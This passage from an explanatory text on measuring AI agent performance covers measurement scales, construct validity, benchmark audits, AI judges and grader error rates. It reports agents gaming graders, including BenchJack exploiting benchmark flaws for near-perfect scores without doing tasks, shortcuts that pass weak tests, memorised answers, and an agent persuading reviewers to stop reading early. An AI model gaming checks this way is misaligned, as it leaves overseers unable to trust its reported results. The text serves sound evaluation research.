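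## Turning a concept into a measurement

An inspector who opens the archive and reads every line of the new program still has to turn the findings into a score. Even with complete evidence and correct arithmetic, that score may not measure what people think it does.

### Which statements about numbers mean something

An object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. *Measurement in Science*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example to introduce measurement theory, which studies when relations among numbers reflect relations among the things people measure.

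The most influential version is the representational theory that Krantz and colleagues published in 1971, which defines measurement as a mapping from relations in the world to relations among numbers. For example, we can assign numbers to rods so that longer rods get larger numbers and the number for two rods placed end to end is the sum of their individual numbers. If one rod's number is twice another's, that reflects a fact about the rods, since two copies of the shorter one reach exactly as far as the longer one. If a reviewer rates two programs 2 and 4 for readability, no comparable fact about the programs makes the second twice as readable.

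In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much we can change the numbers without losing information.

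| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which group something belongs to | Swapping one label for another | Error codes |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Readability ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Clock times |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Running times |

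Under Stevens's test, a statistic suits a scale if the conclusion it supports holds after every change the scale permits. Suppose three reviewers rate one program 3, 3 and 3 for readability, and another 2, 2 and 4. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. But if the ratings show only an order, the top two grades could just as well be 10 and 11 instead of 4 and 5. The second program's mean would then be 4.67, higher than the first's. The medians are 3 and 2 under either labelling, so the first program still ranks higher.

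Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that these averages are wrong to the extent that the gaps between grades are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scale types to choose statistics, partly because this ignores decades of progress in data analysis. The test is still useful as a warning, because if a harmless relabelling changes the winner, the ratings alone don't show which program was better.

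### One comparison, two winners

Running times are on a ratio scale, but people can still average them badly. Suppose program A takes 1 second on one job and 100 seconds on another, while program B takes 10 seconds on each. Dividing B's times by A's gives 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times slower. Dividing A's times by B's gives 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, but now A looks about five times slower.

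The two calculations assume different workloads. An average of ratios equals the ratio of total times if every job takes up the same share of the baseline program's time. With A as the baseline, the short job must run 100 times for every run of the long one. A then takes 200 seconds and B takes 1,010, which is 5.05 times as long. With B as the baseline, each job must run equally often. B then takes 20 seconds and A takes 101, again 5.05 times as long. Each average is right for one workload, but whoever chose the baseline may not have realised they were also choosing a workload.

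The *geometric mean* of n ratios is the nth root of their product. Here it is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, a tie, whichever program is the baseline. The programs' total times can still differ, because a tenfold gain on one job cancels a tenfold loss on the other, however long the jobs take. The total times are equal only if the short job runs exactly ten times as often as the long one.

A company that knows its workload should therefore add up the times, counting each job as often as it runs. The geometric mean suits a benchmark whose users have many different workloads, if the typical proportional change is what matters. A plain average of ratios is justified when the jobs take equal shares of the baseline's time.

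Averaging speeds needs similar care. A runs two jobs at rates of 1 and 0.01 jobs per second, an average of 0.505, while B runs both at 0.1. The average favours A, but running each job once takes A about five times as long as B. The *harmonic mean*, which here is the number of jobs divided by the total time, is about 0.02 for A and 0.1 for B.

*Accelerate Bench* scores a correct program as 1 − T/B, where T is the new program's running time and B is the original's. The average score over several programs equals the share of total time saved only if the originals took equally long and none of the new versions is slower or wrong. A geometric mean would be worse, because a single score of 0 would reduce the whole mean to 0.

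These reversals can happen without a bug or a missing log file, and better grading code would not prevent them. They support the claim that specifying goals for agents depends heavily on measurement.

### A helpful code change

Unlike a second, helpfulness has no agreed definition. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) recommends a four-level framework adapted from Adcock and Collier's work in political science. Suppose the company keeps using its agent to maintain the nightly program and wants to know whether the agent's code changes are helpful.

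The *background concept* is everything people associate with a word such as "helpful". A manager may call a change helpful if it saves staff time. A maintainer may care more about being able to read the code next year, and a new programmer may care more about learning how the program works.

The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe. The company might decide that a change is helpful to the extent that it saves the maintainers time over the next 90 days, and define

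H = W − R − F

W is the number of minutes a maintainer would have needed to make the change, or 0 if the maintainers reject it. R is the number of minutes they spend reviewing and correcting it, and F is the number they spend during the 90 days repairing faults it caused. A change with W = 80, R = 30 and F = 10 saves 80 − 30 − 10 = 40 minutes. A change they reject after 30 minutes of review scores −30.

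The *instrument* is the set of tools and procedures used to produce the number. Here it might include a timer in the review software, written guidance for estimating W, a rule for tracing faults to changes, and a script that does the subtraction.

The *measurements* are the results, perhaps 40, −30 and 15 minutes saved on three changes. Minutes can be added, so the agent saved 25 minutes in total. To draw conclusions about the agent's other changes, the company also has to define which changes it is interested in and how to sample them.

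Separating the levels mainly helps people see what they disagree about. If a maintainer objects that 90 days is too short for readability to matter, the dispute is about the definition, and a better timer won't settle it. If the timer keeps running while a reviewer is at lunch, only the instrument needs fixing. People who can't read the grading code can still help debate the definition. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping were built without settling whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding.

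Writing the definition down also exposes a weakness in H. Its largest component, W, is an estimate because the maintainers didn't make the change themselves, so the score is less precise than it looks.

### Reliability

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the classical theory of *reliability*, the agreement between repeated measurements. In this theory, an observed score X is a true score T plus an error E:

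X = T + E

Reliability is the variance of true scores (T) divided by the variance of observed scores (X). If differences in true scores account for 80 per cent of the variation in observed scores, the reliability is 0.8. The "true score" is what repeated measurements would average out to, so it includes any error that occurs every time. If the company's timer always adds ten minutes, its readings can still be perfectly reliable.

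Lengthening a test makes it more reliable. If one task has reliability ρ, then k comparable tasks have reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one code change measures an agent's general helpfulness with a reliability of only 0.2, using sixteen changes would raise the reliability to 0.8. The 0.2 is an assumption, but Peh and colleagues report that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they get. If the same is true of agents, a single impressive result is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on the next task.

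Graders can also agree often by chance. Two graders who each pass 90 per cent of attempts at random will agree on about 82 per cent of them. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

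A very consistent grader can still measure the wrong thing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. An AI judge that read the transcripts gave the same verdict on the same conversation 98.2 per cent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with a correct one, in only 56.2 per cent of cases. In one conversation, which the customer ended politely, the judge passed the agent even though it had cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy.

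The disagreement alone doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The word "success" was part of the problem. Im had two people label 120 conversations on three separate questions: whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and changed data only when it should have.

### Construct validity

A *construct* is an attribute, such as intelligence or helpfulness, that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that attribute. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for attributes that have no single outcome to check a test against. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains Cronbach and Meehl's solution, a "nomological network", in which a theory of the construct implies what it should correlate with, what it should be distinct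 from, and how stable it should be. No single result validates the test, but each one can rule out some rival interpretations.

Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. H might be a valid basis for deciding whether to keep the agent but a poor measure of its programming skill, because H also depends on how clearly the maintainers write their requests.

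The company could look for several kinds of evidence about H:

- Content: whether the definition covers the parts of helpfulness that matter, and whether the instrument follows the definition.
- Convergent: whether H agrees with other measures of helpfulness, such as the maintainers' own ranking of the changes.
- Discriminant: whether H differs from measures of other things, such as how short the change is.
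- Predictive: whether H predicts something outside the definition, such as which agent the maintainers choose for their next urgent repair.
- Consequential: what happens when people use H. For example, maintainers who know that a timer is running may rush their reviews.

Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect because a high correlation with something desirable seems encouraging. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls for such evidence in studies of dangerous behaviour. For example, a test of strategic deception should not simply detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

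Messick named two main threats to construct validity. *Construct under-representation* means that a measure leaves out part of the concept. H, for example, leaves out any benefit that appears after 90 days. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores depend on something outside the concept. For example, a fast reviewer lowers R, which makes any agent look more helpful. In a study Caban cites, replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

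Sometimes the irrelevant factor makes a test easier. Caban also cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline-booking tasks, presumably because the correct response to those requests was to change nothing. Peh and colleagues analyse a similar problem in tests for people who may use an AI assistant, where a candidate can simply submit the assistant's answer. If this shortcut succeeds with probability c, and F is the probability that the candidate can do the task properly, the chance of passing is

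P = c + (1 − c)F

On the airline tasks, where c = 0.38, an agent that can do half of them and does nothing on the rest would score 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 69 per cent. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut would considerably overestimate the agent's ability.

### How well do benchmarks meet this standard?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 articles, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers chose 445 of these and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

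About 78 per cent of the benchmarks reviewed defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to was given for 53 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. As one example of a sampling problem, the reviewers describe a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so good results don't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

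These figures describe what articles reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never defended its validity. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends before most of today's agent benchmarks appeared.

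A more direct test is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they excluded for technical problems. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than a test of reasoning agrees with a test of knowledge, but often they didn't. A shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. When the researchers separated benchmarks that use an AI judge from all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted greater agreement.

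Scores on one widely reported test of social bias agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues point out that one general ability may raise scores on many benchmarks, which would make reasoning and knowledge hard to separate even with good tests. Safety benchmarks may also agree only weakly because safety has several parts. Desai and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not agents working over many steps.

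The evidence on agents is thinner. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether benchmarks for agent safety measure anything beyond general ability. With only about 20 models, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so its failure to find a smaller one is weak evidence that none exists.

Caban proposes that the validity of an agent evaluation is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its grader. If these were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the evaluation's validity would be at most 0.42. The formula is a useful reminder that errors accumulate, but Caban presents it as a heuristic. It treats validity as the fraction of a signal that survives each stage, and errors at different stages can overlap or cancel out. It seems better to check which conclusions each error affects.

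### Does the company need a concept at all?

The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," a view called *operationalism*. On a strict reading, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a light pulse are two different concepts. Likewise, "helpful" would mean whatever a company's test suite measures, so nobody could ask whether the suite measured helpfulness correctly.

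According to *Measurement in Science*, most philosophers have rejected operationalism as an account of meaning. If a procedure defines its own concept, it can't be wrong, and it becomes hard to explain why scientists talk about measurement error or replace one instrument with a more accurate one. The same problem arises with code changes, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. An operationalist could call passing the tests "helpful-1" and satisfying the maintainers "helpful-2", but the company would still have to decide which it wanted to pay for, so the question of validity would remain. Operationalism is still useful when writing reports, because "it passed these 400 tests" is a safer statement than "it is helpful".

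If the company only wants tonight's run to finish within two hours, it can check with a clock and doesn't need to measure a hidden attribute. This is consistent with Cronbach and Meehl's view, which Branford and Kraft (2026) quote in *The Benchmark Trap*, that construct validation matters when people interpret a test as measuring a quality that isn't "operationally defined". But a clock isn't enough if the company also uses tonight's result to decide whether the agent should take over the payroll program, because that decision requires a belief about what the two jobs have in common. Peh and colleagues note that samples of real work are among the better predictors of how people perform in a job, yet performance on one task predicts performance on another only weakly.

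Others would argue that if a score reliably predicts which changes the maintainers will accept, it doesn't matter what the score measures. Dell and Rambachan accept that how an AI system produces a measurement may not matter when prediction is the only aim. This is a strong argument as long as the agents and their work stay much the same. But someone still has to measure the outcome being predicted, and METR's study found that maintainers' decisions are not very reliable.

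Prediction can also fail when agents start working differently. Suppose short code changes have usually been better, so length predicts acceptance. If the company then tells its agent to keep changes short, the agent may leave out the code that handles errors. The company could have anticipated this problem if it had known why short changes were better.

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further and argues that a benchmark should distinguish a system that has the mechanism behind a capability from one that only produces similar results. That seems too demanding for the company, which has no reason to care how a correct program came about. But Kalaitzidis also offers people who care only about prediction a fair test: we should reject the theory-based approach if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions just as well as tests derived from a theory of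 the capability. The paper applies the approach to one research proposal, which isn't enough to show which kind of test predicts better.

### Measuring something that reacts

People react to being measured, whereas a rod doesn't get longer because someone rewards length. Testing organisations protect their questions because, as Peh and colleagues put it, an item that circulates among candidates "no longer measures what it did". Candidates can answer it from memory, even though its wording hasn't changed.

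Agents can react too. If the company puts H in the agent's instructions, the agent could lower R by writing a confident summary that persuades the reviewer to stop reading early. Any correlation between H and the maintainers' own rankings came from changes whose author wasn't trying to raise H, so it would be weak evidence about the changes this agent writes. Using H as a reward in training could teach the agent the same habit.

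Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that some developers also react to a well-known coding benchmark by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. This can have much the same effect as memorising the answers.

The concept itself may also change. Kalaitzidis borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's term "looping effect" for cases where a classification helps to create the thing it describes. If everyone builds and buys agents according to their test scores, "good at programming" may gradually come to mean "good at passing tests". This differs from Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it but the real target stays the same. The change is not complete in programming, where maintainers such as METR's still apply their own standards.

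Evidence of validity goes out of date. Wallach and colleagues say that people should check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. A more capable model is a new context, and so is a switch from acceptance to training. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's score supports a claim about a capability only if succeeding in the evaluation requires that capability.

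Peh and colleagues recommend finding the strongest low-effort strategy, measuring how well it scores before using the test, and repeating this whenever the model changes. For H, one such strategy is to correct spelling mistakes in the program's comments. Each correction might have taken a maintainer five minutes and takes one minute to review, so it scores 4. A hundred corrections would score 400, or nearly seven hours saved on work that nobody would have done.

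## Building graders: tests, rubrics, AI judges and human review

The company can decide not to count spelling corrections, but it still needs a way to apply that rule to every change the agent makes. It can use automated tests, rubrics, AI judges or human reviewers. These methods rely on different evidence and produce different errors, so two of them can give opposite results for the same attempt.

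### Tests

An automated test runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and checks what the program does. Running a test takes very little effort, but someone has to write it, and it shows only how the program behaves on those inputs.

Benchmark builders often save work by reusing existing tests. SWE-bench, which supplied the problems in METR's study of maintainers, uses the tests that each project's developers wrote for the original fix. The agent's change has to pass them without breaking anything else. Because the tests were written for one particular fix, they can reject another that works just as well.

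*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A bug report says that a date field crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test for the fix requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which the report never mentions. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

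Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to add a cache, which stores data so that a program needn't fetch it twice. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

### Audits of SWE-bench

Problems with SWE-bench's tests were known early on. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), reviewers in 2024 flagged 61.1 per cent of a sample of tasks because the tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3 per cent because the description was unclear. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that 93 software developers screened the tasks, with three reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500 of the 1,699 tasks reviewed and called this set SWE-bench Verified.

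Many flaws survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not state, such as the name of a function. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one code change fixed three bugs and came with tests for all three, but the task described only one. Another 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

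The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that o3 kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason it would fail them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it left out.

Overly strict tests can also reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't give, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from the project's release notes.

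OpenAI switched to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and recommended that others do the same, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review identified 27.4 per cent as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit by one person, who judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

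Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests. They flagged a task if two AI models both judged its tests likely to reject some reasonable solution. Among tasks already known to be good or bad, this method caught 89 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the good ones. It flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 61 per cent of 2,186 failed solutions passed. Some of these are probably still wrong, because when they forced the model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29 per cent of failed solutions to those tasks also passed. The 61 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed solutions that the strict tests had wrongly rejected.

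Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66 per cent of the benchmark. This figure is higher partly because it includes repairs to the grading software, some of which only stopped it from running out of memory. The best system then solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks. Faults in the benchmark had clearly caused many earlier failures. One set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions included 18 that no system had previously solved, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

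These repairs give less support than the earlier examples to the claim that specifying goals depends more on epistemology and measurement than on software engineering. In 212 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the instructions or in what the tests checked, which perfect grading software would not have fixed. In another 247, it was in the grading software or its environment, which is an ordinary engineering problem. These counts are only a rough guide, because many of the repairs in the second group were much alike and not every fault had caused a wrong verdict.

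### Rubrics

Rubrics, like the one for the brief on electric-car chargers, suit work for which nobody can write a decisive test. Someone has to write the items, often separately for each task, and a person or an AI judge has to check them one at a time. Rubrics therefore take more effort than a single overall verdict, but they show where the work fell short.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train language models. Each item has a weight w, and the grader sets c to 1 if the answer satisfies the item and to 0 if it doesn't. A weighted average turns k items into one reward:

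r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Suppose the company wants an agent to write a guide to restarting the nightly program after a failure. The rubric gives 5 points for correct instructions, 3 for a list of the input files and 2 for saying whom to call. A guide that lacks only the list scores 7/10, or 0.7. An ordinary pass-or-fail test is a rubric with one item.

Partial credit helps because many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above average. If every attempt fails a pass-or-fail test, none is above average and the agent learns nothing. A rubric can still give one of those attempts 0.2 and another 0.7. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents, with guidance from subject experts.

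Rubrics can also supplement tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who used tests to reward answers to closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise bad reasoning behind correct mathematical answers.

The weighted average lets minor items make up for a serious failure. A guide with dangerously wrong instructions would still score 0.5 if it had the file list and the phone number. The company could make some items compulsory, but each one adds another chance for the grader to fail a good guide by mistake. If the grader wrongly rejects each satisfied item 5 per cent of the time, independently, a perfect guide has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten compulsory items.

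### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model instructed to assess an attempt. It doesn't need a correct answer to compare the attempt with, and it is cheap. Im spent about $88 producing and judging all 2,160 customer-service conversations in the study of airline and shop agents.

Some AI judges test software by using it. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), an AI agent checks a repaired web application in a browser, at an average cost of 16 cents. It passed 0.2 per cent of the versions with a known bug and 99.8 per cent of those with the official fix. Half-finished repairs would probably be harder to judge.

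A judge's decisions also depend on what its developers show it. Im required a model to approve database changes before the agents made them, but showed it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the model kept rejecting a legitimate change because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers have studied the consistency of AI judges more than their validity. The usual evidence for validity is that a judge agrees with human ratings, but those ratings may themselves be poor. The instructions given to judges also vary between studies. Three papers used AI judges to rate the fluency of the same collection of summaries, but defined fluency differently or not at all.

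Judges can also choose the best of several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge chose among fixes from three models for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The models solved 76.1 per cent of the tasks on average, and a judge that always picked a working fix when there was one would have reached 84.4 per cent. The actual judge reached 78.2 per cent, about a quarter of the way from the average to that maximum.

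### Human review

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a test or rubric, but they are slow. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review 200 flagged tasks, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) considers expert review the best kind of human evaluation but too slow and expensive for continuous use. In practice, teams mainly use expert review to check cheaper graders. Members of the public who choose between two answers are easier to recruit than experts, but they may prefer a long or confident answer to an accurate one.

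Careful reviewers also disagree. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the conversations. They agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 65 per cent on whether it had followed the written policy. After they met to clarify the policy question and judged it again, agreement on that question rose to 74 per cent.

### Three graders, the same conversations

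Im used these labels to check whether the benchmark's database comparison or the AI judge was right. Im also added a third grader, a *trace check*, which uses no AI model and compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

The trace check agreed with the benchmark on 76.1 per cent of conversations and with the judge on 78.2 per cent, far more often than those two agreed with each other. The judge was much more lenient than the benchmark, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

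The table shows how well each grader's verdicts matched human labels of whether the agent handled the task correctly. Im reports errors as shares of all conversations, so the last two columns convert them into shares of the bad and good ones.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| AI judge | 58% | 92% | 3% |
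| Trace check | 77% | 50% | 3% |

The judge seems to have tracked how well the conversation went. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, and the judge passed all 11. The benchmark caught them because the final database was wrong. The trace check caught them too, but it can't determine whether an expected change was the right one, and it missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. In 25 of those 29, a change was needed and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

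No grader measured policy compliance well. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels at least as often as any grader did.

The judge in the table was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger one, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im also gave it the written policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct. The sample is small, and an outside team might have labelled it differently. But even with the policy, the stronger judge was not a safe replacement for checking the database.

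### The arithmetic of grader error

Let p be the true success rate, a the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and b the share of right attempts that it rejects. The grader then reports a success rate of

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a is 8.5 per cent and b is 24 per cent. These rates come from an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by the company Datacurve, reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten AI systems attempt each one three times, and asked an AI judge which attempts were right. The rates are best treated as assumptions, because the judge can be wrong and Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE.

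If half of the attempts are right, the grader reports 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.085, or about 42 per cent. Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here that is (0.4225 − 0.085) / 0.675 = 0.5.

The correction works badly when 1 − a − b is small, because small errors in q become large errors in p. For Im's AI judge, 1 − a − b is only about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by about 20 points. The formula also assumes that the error rates hold for the agent being graded, but an agent that remembers the function names in the tests will face fewer wrong rejections than one that doesn't.

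A grader's wrong acceptances matter far more on hard tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds only 2 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right, and the grader accepts about 15 of them. The grader also accepts about 83 of the 980 wrong ones. The reported success rate is then nearly 10 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

If the grader's verdicts are the reward in training, most rewarded attempts are then wrong. This does limited harm if the errors are random. A right attempt still earns 0.76 on average and a wrong one 0.085, so training favours right answers, though more slowly and with more noise. It does much more harm if the wrong attempts that pass have something in common, such as skipping a case that the tests never check. An agent that took this shortcut would earn 1 every time, more than the average of 0.76 for doing the task properly. On a hard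 task, it is also likely to find the shortcut first, because there are so few right attempts to learn from.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) notes that a grader that accepts wrong answers can limit the accuracy an agent reaches by resampling. At these rates, an agent that keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer will still end up with a wrong one about 85 per cent of the time.

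Better tests can make a large difference. DeepSWE uses hand-written tests that, according to Epoch AI, check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Datacurve reports that these tests accept 0.3 per cent of wrong attempts and reject 1.1 per cent of right ones. At those rates, if 2 per cent of attempts were right, about 13 per cent of accepted attempts would be wrong.

### Checking the whole evaluation

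A good scoring rule can still give bad results if the task is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Agentic Benchmark Checklist based on two conditions. *Task validity* means an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded.

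The checklist has different questions for different graders. If a grader searches an answer for a key phrase, does it account for the word "not"? If it compares databases, does it also check the parts that the agent should have left alone? If it tests a program on random inputs, can those inputs expose a faulty program? For example, tests for a program that should turn negative numbers into zero and leave others unchanged must include positive numbers, or a program that always returns zero will pass.

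Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in the reporting of results in all ten. One benchmark overstated agents' success at writing correct code by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed too many cases.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that attacks benchmarks automatically. A coding agent studies how a benchmark works, looks for weaknesses and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The flaws included poor separation between agent and grader, answers the agent could access, excessive permissions, and graders that relied on information the agent could alter.

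These are mostly failures of security engineering, so they are also evidence against the claim that measurement is the main problem. They show what an agent could do but not how often agents do it. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent makes the result misleading whether or not the agent understood that intent.

BenchJack can also repair the vulnerabilities it finds. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks it could cheat on from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. On two of them, it fell to zero within three rounds. This is encouraging, although another attacker might find vulnerabilities that BenchJack missed.

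### The order of work

A careful builder first writes down the success condition, then derives both the agent's instructions and the grader from it. *Multi-step SWE* bases both on something that already exists, such as the documented behaviour of a well-known database program. Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state every new behaviour that the tests checked, but not how to produce it. To test a repaired instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution. They kept the repair only if the engineer's program passed the tests.

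The company then needs to collect good and bad attempts to test the grader. At a minimum, the grader should pass a known solution and fail an empty one, but graders with serious faults can do that. The collection also needs good programs that work differently from the company's own solution, and bad ones that are nearly right, such as the one that loses late payments.

The builder can then measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. A grader that rejects all 30 bad attempts in a test could still accept nearly 10 per cent of bad attempts in the long run. Training on hard tasks needs much stronger evidence. For example, an agent might get only 2 per cent of its attempts right, and the grader might reject 24 per cent of those. At least 90 per cent of the accepted answers would then be right only if the grader accepted fewer than about 0.17 per cent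 of wrong ones. To be reasonably confident of that, the builder would need to see the grader reject more than 1,700 bad attempts without a mistake.

Builders should also be slow to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes 28 defects in one set of graders, and its researchers had first blamed the model for all but one. At least 24 caused wrong rejections and only two caused wrong acceptances. This may be partly because a wrong rejection looks like a puzzling failure, while nobody complains about a wrong acceptance. The paper suggests that if several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the grader, the grader may be wrong.

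After that, someone should try to fool the grader, ideally a person or an agent that had no part in building it. They should try doing nothing, doing only the easy part, and fitting the work to the visible tests. Any trick that works should be added to the collection of bad attempts.

Finally, the builder revises the grader and measures both error rates again, using fresh attempts because the revised grader is fitted to the old ones. Both rates need remeasuring because correcting one kind of error can easily cause the other. If the company tightens its table comparison to catch lost payments, it should check that the new version doesn't reject a good program for writing the same rows in a different order.

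## Why a good measure fails when it is optimised

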